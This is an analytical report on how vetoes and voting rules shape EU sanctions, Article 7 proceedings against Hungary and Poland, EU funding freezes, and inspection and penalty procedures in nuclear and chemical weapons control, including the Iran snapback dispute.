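Hungary at first continued to block Ukraine's accession talks. Magyar approved the first cluster, or group of subjects for negotiation, in June, after Ukraine agreed to change its laws on the language, education and political rights of its Hungarian minority, according to Xinhua's *Hungary greenlights Ukraine's EU accession negotiations after minority rights progress* (2026). Two more clusters opened in October, after Hungary lifted another veto, according to Euronews' *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (2026). Republika English's *Hungary plans to withdraw its blockade of Ukraine's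 EU accession talks* (2026) reports that diplomats said in November that Hungary would drop its objections to the last two. Magyar used the same leverage as Orbán, but his demands were clearly connected to Ukraine's membership, since candidates are supposed to respect minority rights.

Bulgaria soon began blocking sanctions itself. Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, reported that Prime Minister Rumen Radev promised in June to veto the 21st package, which he said could damage the Bulgarian economy. Radio Bulgaria's *Bulgaria ties three exemptions from Russia sanctions to national interest* reports that the government asked the EU to exempt three people, including Patriarch Kirill and Vagit Alekperov of the oil company Lukoil.

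The EU dropped its plans to sanction Lukoil's chief and Kirill, the leader of the Russian Orthodox Church, after Bulgaria's veto, according to Jozwiak's *EU Reverses Course, Not Expected To Sanction Russian Orthodox Church Leader*. Bulgaria had an economic reason to worry about sanctions on Lukoil's leaders, because the company bought the country's only oil refinery in 1999. An economic reason for protecting Kirill is harder to see. Bulgaria's foreign minister warned that targeting him could increase hostility to the EU (Euronews, *Sanctions should be ‘economic’ not ‘symbolic’, Bulgarian FM says*, 2026). Hungary had also protected Kirill in 2022.

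Ministers adopted the rest of the package on 23 July. It added 218 people and organisations to the sanctions lists, the largest batch in four years, according to The Sofia Globe's *EU's 21st package of sanctions on Russia* (2026). Governments had first weakened the package in disputes over Russian fish, travel visas and an oil price cap, as Jozwiak describes in *EU's 'Swiss Cheese' Russian Sanctions Package Exposes Persistent Divisions*.

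The hardest fight came in September, when the lists of sanctioned people and companies were due to expire. The Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews, citing Politico, reported that Slovakia rejected a twelve-month renewal. Slovakia also wanted the EU to remove Alisher Usmanov, a Russian-Uzbek metals billionaire, from the lists. Zoria (2026) reports in *EU sanctions rollover stalls over Russian oligarch Usmanov* that France then backed that demand. With no agreement near, ambassadors postponed the deadline by a week, to 22 September.

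France cited national security to get a name removed from the EU's Russia sanctions list, according to *EU renews Russia sanctions* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune. Luxembourg then asked for the same treatment for Mikhail Fridman, a Russian businessman who was suing it for $16 billion. France's success had given other governments little reason not to try.

The other governments agreed to take both men off the sanctions list in return for a three-year renewal of the sanctions on roughly 3,000 others. Latvia held out longest, but its veto was of little use because blocking the deal would have ended the sanctions on everyone listed, and Latvia wanted them more than most members did. It abstained, which let the renewal pass. Its prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said that France had agreed to start talks about Latvia joining a French nuclear deterrence initiative. It is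 unclear whether this was a reward for abstaining.

Accounts differ on who else abstained. The Brussels Times' *EU members extend Russia sanctions but delist two oligarchs* (2026) names Belgium, while Großwald's *Council Renews the EU's Russia Individual Listings for 36 Months* (2026) names Estonia. Großwald also reports that the three Baltic states put Usmanov and Fridman on their national sanctions lists. Those lists keep the two men out of banks in the Baltic states, but the other 24 EU members no longer have to freeze the men's money.

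The three-year term changes which governments benefit from the veto. The sanctions stay in force until September 2029 unless every government agrees to lift them, so a government that wants another name removed from the list now has to persuade all the others, including Latvia.

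## How did Hungary and Poland shield each other from EU sanctions?

While Orbán was trading his vetoes for concessions, the other governments had a legal way to take away his vote. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union lets them suspend the rights of a member state that seriously and persistently breaches the Union's values, such as democracy, the rule of law and respect for human rights. They have never suspended any state's rights.

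EU governments agreed on Article 7 in 1997, when they were preparing to admit former communist countries and worried that one might return to authoritarian rule. They wrote the procedure for a single offender. By September 2018 the EU had opened cases against two members, and each could protect the other.

### From a warning to a suspension

Article 7 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* provides for a warning, a finding of breach and a suspension of rights.

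The European Commission, the European Parliament or a third of the member states can ask the Council, where ministers meet, to declare a "clear risk of a serious breach". Ministers must first hear the accused government, and they can send it recommendations. Both the declaration and any recommendations require Parliament's consent and a four-fifths majority in the Council. The accused government has no vote and is not counted in the total, so at least 21 of the other 26 governments must vote in favour.

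To go further, the European Council, where national leaders meet, must find that a "serious and persistent breach" exists. The leaders must agree unanimously, again without the accused state. Only the Commission or a third of the member states can propose this finding, and Parliament must consent to it. The treaty does not require the leaders to issue a warning first.

Ministers can then suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote in the Council, by a qualified majority. Article 238 of the EU's other main treaty, in EUR-Lex's 2016 version, requires the support of 72% of the participating states, instead of the usual 55%, and they must represent 65% of those states' population. The suspended state must still obey EU law.

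| Decision | Who takes it | Votes needed, with one of 27 members excluded | Fewest governments that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning of a clear risk | Ministers | 21 of 26 | 6 |
| Finding of a serious and persistent breach | National leaders | No vote against | 1 |
| Suspension of rights | Ministers | 19 of 26, with 65% of the population | 8, or fewer with more than 35% of the population |

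There are good reasons to make the finding difficult. Governments can disagree about what the rule of law requires, and a majority might want to punish a government whose politics it dislikes. A suspended state would have to follow new laws it could not vote on, which is close to what Pettit calls domination. Buchanan and Tullock's model also supports near-unanimity for decisions that take away rights members already have.

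If the treaty had let EU leaders overrule a single objector, an accused government would still have needed only two allies among the other 26 to block sanctions. But Hungary and Poland could not have protected each other without help from a third government.

### How two accused governments defeat the procedure

Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) excludes only "the Member State in question" from the vote. The Hungarian leader can therefore defeat a finding against Poland by voting against it, and the Polish leader can do the same when the leaders vote on Hungary.

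Under Article 354, an abstention does not prevent the finding, so a government that wants to protect another must openly vote no. A government that would be embarrassed to defend its ally in public cannot protect it by abstaining.

Poland's Law and Justice party won power in October 2015 and began to take control of the Constitutional Tribunal, the court that can strike down Polish laws. On 8 January 2016, before the EU had opened any case, Orbán announced that Hungary would block Article 7 sanctions against Poland.

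In *Can Poland be Sanctioned by the EU?* (Verfassungsblog, 2016), the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele called Hungary's power to protect Poland a fellow-traveller veto. The Commission had given Poland until 27 October 2016 to publish and obey all the court's judgments, but a few days before the deadline, the Polish government had still not published two key ones. Scheppele argued that the government had no reason to give in, because it could already see that the procedure would end in a Hungarian veto.

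### Eight years of hearings

The Commission opened the case against Poland in December 2017. In September 2018 Parliament opened one against Hungary, by 448 votes to 197 with 48 abstentions. Parliament needed two-thirds of the votes cast. Hungary asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the decision, arguing that abstentions should count as votes cast, which would have lowered the share in favour from 69% to 65%, below the threshold. The Court ruled against Hungary in 2021. By then, Poland had promised to vote against any sanctions on Hungary.

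Ministers then heard both governments repeatedly but never voted on a warning. *Article 7 TEU* (Kochenov 2019) shows that some ministers had little interest in hearing the accusations. The Council's hearing rules gave the Commission 20 minutes to present a case it had started, but did not automatically invite Parliament to present its own. The Council declined to hear Judith Sargentini, the member of Parliament who had written the report on Hungary. Poland's foreign minister said "Article 7 is dead" on television in December 2018.

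Hungary had its eighth hearing on 27 May 2025, according to European Movement Ireland's *Article 7 and Hungary's voting rights in the EU*. The former Belgian prime minister Sophie Wilmès, who worked on Parliament's next report about Hungary, said, "We have lost count of the hearings". In November 2025 the European Parliament (2025) voted 415 to 193 for a resolution which found that the situation had become considerably worse since the case began. Parliament also wanted the EU to move to the sanctions stage, but it cannot propose that itself.

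The Commission closed Poland's case in 2024, after a coalition led by Donald Tusk had replaced the Law and Justice government. It based the decision on the new government's action plan and some changes that the old government had already made. Maurice (2026) finds in *Hungary after Orbán?*, a European Policy Centre paper, that the Commission closed the case too early. Tusk's coalition lacked the seats to change the constitution, and two successive presidents close to Law and Justice blocked its laws. The body that had appointed about a third of Poland's serving judges was still choosing new ones in 2026, although the EU's Court considers that Poland set it up unlawfully.

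### Could the EU have barred both governments from voting?

Before either case had begun, Scheppele proposed that the EU open proceedings against Hungary and Poland at the same time to keep them from vetoing action against each other. Neither could block a warning against the other, because a warning does not need unanimity. Once both had been warned, she argued, neither should be allowed to vote on whether the other had committed a serious breach. She wrote that letting a government under warning acquit another of the same offence would make a "mockery of European values".

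Her article is not entirely clear about when a government would lose its vote. Some passages require only that the EU has opened a case against it, while others require that it has already received a warning. If opening a case were enough, Hungary and Poland would both have been barred from September 2018, but the Commission could then take away a government's vote on these matters just by accusing it. Requiring a warning would reduce the risk of abuse, but 21 governments would have had to vote to warn both countries, and they never voted to warn either.

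Scheppele also wrote that the treaties do not expressly bar the accused state from voting on its own case, and that everyone had merely assumed that it could not. If so, lawyers could also assume that other accused states cannot vote on the case. But Manuel Müller, a reader commenting under her article, pointed out that Article 354 expressly bars the accused state but no others. The constitutional lawyer Gábor Halmai agreed. Another reader, Filip Czerwiński, saw no way around the problem, since changing the treaty would require the consent of Hungary and Poland.

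In *The use of Article 7 as a protection tool*, Painot answers this objection by appealing to the treaty's purpose. Under the EU law principle of *effet utile* ("useful effect"), lawyers should read an unclear provision in the way that makes it work. If two accused states can always save each other, Article 7 can never lead to a sanction against either. On this reading, the leaders should disregard Poland's and Hungary's votes on each other's cases.

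Many lawyers find the textual objection stronger because the principle applies when a provision is unclear, and "the Member State in question" is fairly clear. Article 7 also still works, at least on paper, when only one government is in breach. But a government accused of capturing its courts has an obvious interest in how the leaders judge another government accused of the same thing, and excluding the accused government from the vote makes little sense if it can swap votes with a partner.

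Nobody has tested the argument. To do so, the leaders would have had to disregard a vote against the finding and declare a breach anyway. The sanctioned state could then have asked the Court of Justice to check whether the leaders had followed the procedure, and a defeat there would have been very embarrassing for the EU.

Some lawyers have looked for an answer outside Article 7. Armin von Bogdandy and Luke Dimitrios Spieker argue that the treaty's list of values in Article 2 places duties on governments that take part in EU decisions. A critic writing in Verfassungsblog (2025) objects that the two keep extending Article 2 while offering fewer and fewer standards for applying it. Their reading would also remove a protection that the governments deliberately put into Article 7.

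### How much did the shield matter?

The fellow-traveller veto explains why neither country could lose its vote as long as both governments stayed in power and kept their promises, but not why ministers never issued a warning. Blocking a warning takes six governments, and Hungary and Poland could each give the other only one vote.

The shield may have indirectly discouraged a warning, because ministers who expected the leaders' vote to fail had less reason to confront a colleague. But a warning would have been useful by itself, since it would have put the judgment of at least 21 governments on record and could have included specific recommendations. According to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026), which several Hungarian civil society groups wrote together, ministers never sent Hungary any recommendations.

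The change of government in Poland provides a rough test of how much the Polish veto mattered. Tusk took office in December 2023 and had no wish to protect Orbán. If the veto had been the main obstacle, ministers should have moved faster after that, but they had still not voted on a warning when Orbán lost power more than two years later.

By then Orbán had another protector, Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, who promised in January 2024 to oppose any attempt to take away Hungary's vote. The EU had no Article 7 case against Slovakia, so Scheppele's proposal would not have stopped Fico from voting. But he could not have blocked a warning by himself, and his promise may not have reassured Orbán entirely. bne IntelliNews' *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure* cites a report by the investigative site VSquare that Orbán had come to see the procedure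 as a genuine threat.

Several other things probably kept ministers from voting:

- Kochenov thinks that richer members feared for their business interests. The single market ties their economies closely to Hungary's and Poland's, and Article 7 requires an open confrontation.
- Orbán's party belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, until 2021. Maurice writes that the EPP protected him until then.
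- The other governments regularly needed Hungary's consent on sanctions and Ukraine, and a formal warning would have made that harder to get.
- Some governments may have worried that they could be next.

It is unclear how much each of these mattered, or whether 21 governments ever wanted a warning. Researchers studying the EU's wider response also found problems beyond the voting rule. Pech and Scheppele (2017), in *Illiberalism Within*, judged that the efforts of all the main EU institutions had been ineffective up to that point. Hanelt (2024), in *Supranational Tug of War*, followed the two cases to the end of 2021 and found that the EU often reacted slowly.

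### What the Court could do

Hungary and Poland could not veto a court ruling. If the Commission believes a member state is breaking EU law, it can sue in the Court of Justice without the other governments' agreement. Kochenov compares the Court to the last soldier standing, because the Council would not act and the other institutions had achieved little.

The Court's biggest success came in Poland in 2018. The government had lowered the retirement age of Supreme Court judges, which would have removed about a third of them at once. In October the Court ordered Poland to suspend the change while it considered the case, and by the end of the year Poland had reinstated the judges.

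Hungary had used almost the same method six years earlier, with more success. The Commission challenged Hungary's early retirement of judges as age discrimination, and the Court ruled against Hungary in November 2012. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and most of the judges did not get their jobs back. The Court's intervention worked better in Poland because it came before the change was hard to reverse and treated the change as an attack on judicial independence.

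The Court can also fine a government that disobeys it. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for keeping a disciplinary chamber that could punish judges for their rulings. Poland replaced the chamber the following year, but the Court did not think this was enough to end the fine, which grew to more than €500 million. The Commission collected it by deducting it from Poland's EU funds.

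Fines did not change Hungary's asylum policy. In June 2024 the Court fined Hungary €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for ignoring an earlier judgment on the treatment of asylum seekers. By the election of April 2026, the daily fines alone had reached about €670 million, and Orbán had still not complied, evidently because he valued the policy more than the money.

### How the EU withheld money

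The EU had much larger sums to withhold. In 2020 it prepared Regulation 2020/2092, which lets ministers suspend payments to a member state if breaches of the rule of law put the EU's budget at risk. The Commission proposes a suspension, and ministers adopt it by a normal qualified majority. The accused government may vote, unlike under Article 7, but Hungary and Poland together have about a tenth of the EU's population, too little for a blocking minority.

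They could not block the regulation itself either, because it also needed only a qualified majority. So in November 2020 they held up the EU's seven-year budget and its €750 billion Covid-19 recovery fund, which did need unanimity. This put their own share of the money at risk too, and the other 25 governments began to discuss a recovery fund without them.

Under a compromise the leaders reached in December, Hungary and Poland accepted the regulation, and the Commission agreed not to use it until the Court had ruled on their legal challenge. The Court rejected the challenge in February 2022. The Commission started the procedure against Hungary that April, a few weeks after Orbán won another election. The two governments' veto over the budget delayed the regulation's use by more than a year but did not stop it.

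In December 2022, ministers froze €6.3 billion, or 55% of the money committed to three Hungarian development programmes, as Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026) reports. They also barred new EU grants to the public trusts that ran many Hungarian universities. This shut the universities' students and researchers out of exchange and research programmes.

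Regulation 2020/2092 has affected only Hungary. Most of the money the EU withheld fell under other rules, which made payments from particular funds depend on reforms or respect for basic rights. The Commission decides whether a country has met these conditions.

| Country | What the EU withheld | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | €137 billion, mainly recovery and development money | The Commission released it in 2024, after the change of government |
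| Hungary | €6.3 billion in development money under Regulation 2020/2092 | Ministers released €4.2 billion in October 2026 |
| Hungary | €10.4 billion in recovery money | The new government said in August 2026 that it had met the conditions for about €10 billion |
| Hungary | Other development money, tied to basic rights | The Commission released €10.2 billion in December 2023 and continued to withhold some of the rest |

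Unlike the sanctions on Russia, the freeze of December 2022 had no end date, so Orbán needed a Commission proposal and a qualified majority to lift it. EU money also expires if a country cannot use it in time. According to Maurice, Hungary permanently lost €1 billion at the end of 2024 and another €1 billion a year later. These losses probably account for most of the difference between the €6.3 billion that ministers froze and the €4.2 billion they released.

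Hungary's vetoes on other subjects still gave it a way to recover money, as the disputed release of December 2023 suggests.

### Pressure and elections

The financial pressure led Hungary and Poland to make some reforms while Orbán was in office, but neither government gave up much power. Hungary changed its rules on the courts in 2023 to qualify for the €10.2 billion. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee found that these reforms worked poorly. In Poland, the Law and Justice government replaced its disciplinary chamber but left most of its other changes to the courts in place.

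Larger changes came after voters removed them. Péter Magyar's government says it changed more than 100 laws within a few months of taking office. It gave more power to the agency that monitors the use of EU funds, tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and applied to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates fraud against the EU budget. Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026) reports that ministers ended the freeze on 13 October 2026.

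The frozen money may have helped Magyar win by giving him a good argument: he could tell voters that corruption under Orbán was costing them billions and that he would bring the money home. Maurice estimates that Hungary's share of the recovery fund was worth about 5% of its annual economic output. But Orbán won easily in April 2022, when the EU was already holding back the recovery money, so withholding money does not reliably bring down a government. Hungarians also had many other reasons to vote for a change in 2026.

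The size of the victory also mattered. Magyar's party, Tisza, won two-thirds of the seats in the Hungarian parliament, enough to change the constitution. Tusk had no such majority in Poland, and when the EU released the money all at once in 2024, it gave up its leverage over the politicians blocking his reforms. Maurice recommended paying Hungary in stages, as it carried out each reform.

### Ending Hungary's case

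Hungary's Article 7 case was still open in early December 2026. Magyar said that Parliament must first withdraw the complaint and ministers must then close the case (The Jordan Times' *Hungary seeks Irish help to end EU censure proceedings*). In June he announced that he and Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, had agreed to finish the process by autumn (bne IntelliNews' *Hungary nears exit from Article 7 procedure after Magyar-Metsola talks* (2026)).

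The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners wanted ministers to wait until they could see how the reforms worked. The case covers subjects that the funding conditions leave out or only touch on, including the electoral system, media freedom and minority rights. One test is a law that restricts children's access to material about homosexuality and gender change. By September the government had neither repealed it nor said it would, according to Genovese (2026), *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*.

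Withdrawing the complaint takes a two-thirds majority in Parliament, or 480 votes if all 719 members take part. The EPP, which Tisza has joined, has 184 members and wants to end the case. Three groups further to the right have almost 200 members between them and never supported the case. Together, these groups are roughly 100 votes short, so they need many of the Socialists and liberals.

The Socialists have used this position. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reports that they are demanding more democratic reforms, and that the question has become tied to talks over who gets Parliament's top jobs for the second half of its term. Even without a unanimity rule, a group whose votes are hard to replace can hold out for something unrelated. Tineke Strik, the Dutch MEP in charge of the file, expects her report on Hungary's progress in early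 2027.

### Suspending the vote of a new member

The EU may soon admit more countries, and each will get the same vetoes as the existing members. In October 2026 the European Commission raised the idea of accession treaties that would let the EU suspend a new member's voting rights, one of the reforms discussed in its *Questions and answers on the pre-enlargement policy reviews* (2026).

An accession treaty has the same legal rank as the EU's main treaties, so it could set an easier test than Article 7 for suspending a new member's vote. If the decision still needed unanimity, one friendly government could block it, as under Article 7. Letting ministers decide by qualified majority would prevent this.

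Candidates would find such a clause hard to refuse because they need every member's consent to join. The clause might help them join by reassuring governments that fear another Orbán. But it would create two classes of member. An older member that took political control of its courts could still rely on an ally's veto, while a newer member that did the same could lose its vote. Newer members might also hesitate to oppose the larger states on other matters if they thought those states could use the clause against them.

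How long the safeguard lasted would also matter. The treaty under which Hungary joined the EU in May 2004 contained safeguards against new members that failed to keep their commitments, though these did not affect voting rights. They expired after three years, before Orbán returned to power in 2010.

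## How have weapons-control bodies kept one state from stopping inspections and penalties?

Article 7 fails when an accused government has an ally with a veto. American officials worried about a similar problem in 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs and was proposing to put atomic energy under international control. If a state broke the agreement, the Security Council would be responsible for punishing it, and any permanent member could veto the penalty to protect itself or an ally.

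### The Baruch Plan

The UN's Atomic Energy Commission consisted of Canada and the eleven states then on the Security Council. On 14 June 1946 the American representative, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own or manage all atomic activities that were dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

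Baruch wanted the treaty to set penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the commission, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He added that a state which seized a plant might build a bomb within twelve months, leaving little time for debate.

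A year earlier, the United States had itself insisted on the veto. Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, attributes the change to the bomb's destructive power and to growing distrust of the Soviet Union. The experts who drafted an earlier version of the plan for the State Department left out penalties. They thought of the Authority as an alarm. If a government threw out the inspectors, the others would have about a year to respond, by war if necessary. Baruch thought this offered too little security and persuaded President Truman to add penalties that no state could veto.

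Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko presented a Soviet plan that put disarmament first. Governments would ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and then set up a system of control. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Gromyko rejected any limit on the veto.

In December the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. It called for a treaty that banned any veto protecting a wilful violator, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Ten members voted in favour, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote took place in the commission, where nobody had a veto, although *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes it as a Security Council vote in which the abstentions amounted to a veto. The report then went to the Council, where in 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed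 a resolution that would have approved the commission's work.

### Why the plan failed

Several prominent Americans thought the veto was the wrong issue for Baruch to fight over. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if one country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond as they saw fit, even by declaring war, whatever the Council did. Dean Acheson of the State Department and the columnist Walter Lippmann also thought the veto would make little difference once the agreement had broken down. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and call the veto strategically irrelevant.

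This is convincing if the offender is a great power, since the only serious penalty would be war, and winning a vote would not make war easier to fight. It is less convincing for a smaller offender, which a great power's veto could protect from UN sanctions.

The order of the steps was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto. The Authority would begin with a survey of the world's uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union would have to reveal its deposits while the United States still had its bombs and factories. Wallace said the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium reserves and the progress of its scientists, both secret. The United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process partway through and lost little.

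The Soviet plan had the opposite fault. The United States would have destroyed its bombs first and then had to hope the Soviet Union would agree to inspections. Truman told Baruch not to "throw away our gun" until he was sure nobody else could arm. The American delegation never said when the United States would destroy its bombs, only that safeguards had to be working first.

Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Wu cites, considered the quarrel over the veto perhaps the most fundamental disagreement and thought it gave the Soviet Union an easy excuse to reject the plan. In 1947 the Soviet Union suggested that the inspecting body could take some decisions by majority vote. Wu thinks the Americans missed a chance to explore this offer and blames Baruch's stubbornness, although by her own account he had resigned after the December vote.

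A better voting rule would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Soviet cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb. OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history, goes slightly too far in finding that neither side showed the least inclination to change its position. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that the episode has become a cautionary tale for researchers who study how governments might control artificial intelligence.

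### Majority votes at the IAEA

Governments settled for a much weaker arrangement in 1957, when they founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States keep their own reactors and uranium, and the agency's inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

Under the IAEA's Statute, each member of its Board of Governors has one vote, and most decisions need a majority of those present and voting, though the budget needs two-thirds. No member has a veto, so a great power cannot stop the board from finding that an ally has broken the rules. Because abstentions do not count, the board can act with the support of fewer than half its members. In June 2011 it reported Syria to the Security Council for secretly building a reactor, with 17 of its 35 members in favour, 6 against and 11 abstaining.

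The board can do little to punish a state by itself. It can cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of materials the agency supplied, but this would hardly stop a government determined to build a bomb. For anything stronger, it has to turn to the Security Council, where the veto applies. The board reported Syria to the Council over the votes of Russia and China, and the Council took no action.

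Whether a report to the Security Council leads to penalties depends largely on the Council's permanent members. After the IAEA board reported Iran in 2006, the Council ordered it to stop some of its nuclear work and later imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russian and Chinese support. On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, when 14 votes would have been enough. Russia, China and Niger voted against. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) notes that the report does not itself impose sanctions. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China joined Iran in condemning the decision.

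The board also could not get its inspectors into the sites they most wanted to see, because Iran had refused them access to the facilities that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025. Before the attacks, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level usually used in weapons. It has been unable to check what happened to this stockpile. Iran says the attacks made safe access impossible, and its president offered to accept inspections only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

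A majority can therefore declare a state in breach over its objections, but it cannot make that state admit inspectors. The finding still has some value, because other governments learn from it what the inspectors could not verify, and those that want to impose their own sanctions have a better justification.

### Two ways to approve an inspection

Most weapons inspections do not need a vote. Chemical weapons inspectors, for example, make routine visits to plants that governments have declared. A vote matters more when one state accuses another of hiding something, because the accused state may have allies on the body that decides whether to investigate.

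The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes challenge inspections very hard to stop. Any member can demand one at any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part in the decision.

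The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments adopted in 1996, has the opposite default. If a member suspects a secret nuclear explosion, an on-site inspection takes place only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council vote for it. An earlier draft required only a simple majority, but American and Chinese negotiators agreed on the higher number.

Suppose that in each council about two-fifths of the members favour an inspection, about two-fifths oppose it and the rest abstain.

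| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | 41 | 51 |
| In favour of the inspection | 16 | 20 |
| Against | 17 | 21 |
| Abstaining | 8 | 10 |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop it | 30 to approve it |
| Result | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |

Abstentions help the accuser under the chemical weapons rule, which counts votes against an inspection, and the accused under the test-ban rule, which counts votes in favor. Eleven members can ensure that a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead by abstaining or not turning up, while 22 can prevent a test-ban inspection in the same way. An accused state with powerful friends may find it fairly easy to persuade other governments to abstain, but it would be much harder to persuade 31 of them to vote against an inspection at half a day's notice.

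The chemical weapons rule gives members less protection against a malicious accusation than the test-ban rule does, so the convention protects them during the inspection. The accused state can cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over what the inspectors see, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to address the accusation. A government that fears spying may still prefer the test-ban rule, because hiding secrets from inspectors is less reliable than keeping them out.

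Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection needs the council's approval to start but then continues by default. The inspectors must send the council a progress report within 25 days, after which the inspection goes on unless a majority of all the members, 26 of 51, vote to end it. Drilling for radioactive debris still needs 26 votes in favour. It is therefore easiest for the accused state's friends to block an inspection before it starts, when there is least evidence.

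No state has used either procedure. Governments have publicly accused one another of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but none has demanded a challenge inspection, even though the rules make one almost impossible to block. An accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence, and it would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. The accused state might also demand an inspection in return. Serious violations would also have to go to the Security Council for enforcement, as they do from the IAEA.

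Nobody can request a test-ban inspection yet because the treaty is not in force. It can take effect only after 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. Eight of them, including the United States, China, India and Iran, have not done so, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. The negotiators gave each of the 44 the power to keep the treaty from taking effect, even though they made sure that no single state could block an inspection.

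### How snapback turned the veto around

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 used the default outcome to deal with the veto over penalties. Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions quickly if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed a new sanctions resolution. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously, therefore included a procedure called snapback:

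1. A state that takes part in the deal tells the Council that another participant is seriously failing to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council does not adopt that resolution by the deadline, the old sanctions return.

The five permanent members still had their vetoes, but the Council would now vote on keeping the sanctions lifted, not on restoring them. Russia and China would need nine votes for such a resolution, and the United States, Britain or France could veto it. A government that wanted the sanctions back therefore no longer needed Russian or Chinese consent.

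| Decision on Iran | If the Council adopts nothing | Permanent members that can get their way with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing new sanctions | There are no new sanctions | Those that oppose sanctions |
| Keeping the old sanctions lifted | The old sanctions return | Those that want sanctions |
| Extending the mandate of the sanctions experts | The mandate ends | Those that oppose monitoring |

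The first attempt to use snapback failed because Council members disputed who could start it. In August 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier, argued that it still counted as a participant under Resolution 2231. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members disagreed. The Council's president took no action on the American notice, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

France, Germany and Britain had never left the deal. They started the procedure on 28 August 2025, about seven weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire, and offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored inspectors' access, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only four votes. Russia and China then proposed a six-month delay, which also got four. Neither draft got the nine votes required to pass,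 so the Western governments did not have to use their vetoes. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

### The dispute over whether snapback was valid

Iran, Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its procedure for settling disputes. They also say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme. They repeated this at the IAEA board in September 2026, according to Iran Daily's *Iran vows to protect own rights against ‘flawed’ IAEA resolution*.

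Under Resolution 2231, the resolution does not expire in the normal way if snapback has already restored the sanctions, so the October date had no effect if the European notice was valid. If the notice was invalid, the sanctions never returned and the resolution expired on schedule. Snapback has no procedure for deciding whether a notice is valid. The UN Secretary-General acknowledged that the sanctions were back, but he cannot make Russia and China enforce them.

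In September 2026 the dispute reached the panel of experts whose job is to monitor the sanctions. Snapback had restored it along with the sanctions, but the panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September unless the Council renewed it. Russia objected even to holding a meeting, arguing that the agenda item no longer existed. France, which held the presidency, replied that the Council was legally required to deal with the renewal. The meeting went ahead because a permanent member cannot veto the agenda.

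On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate of the UN's panel of experts on Iran sanctions by a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The American delegation accused Russia and China of trying to suppress reports about their own dealings with Iran, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Lederer reports that the sanctions remain in effect. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise work on ballistic missiles, but the UN no longer has a panel to investigate who is breaking them.

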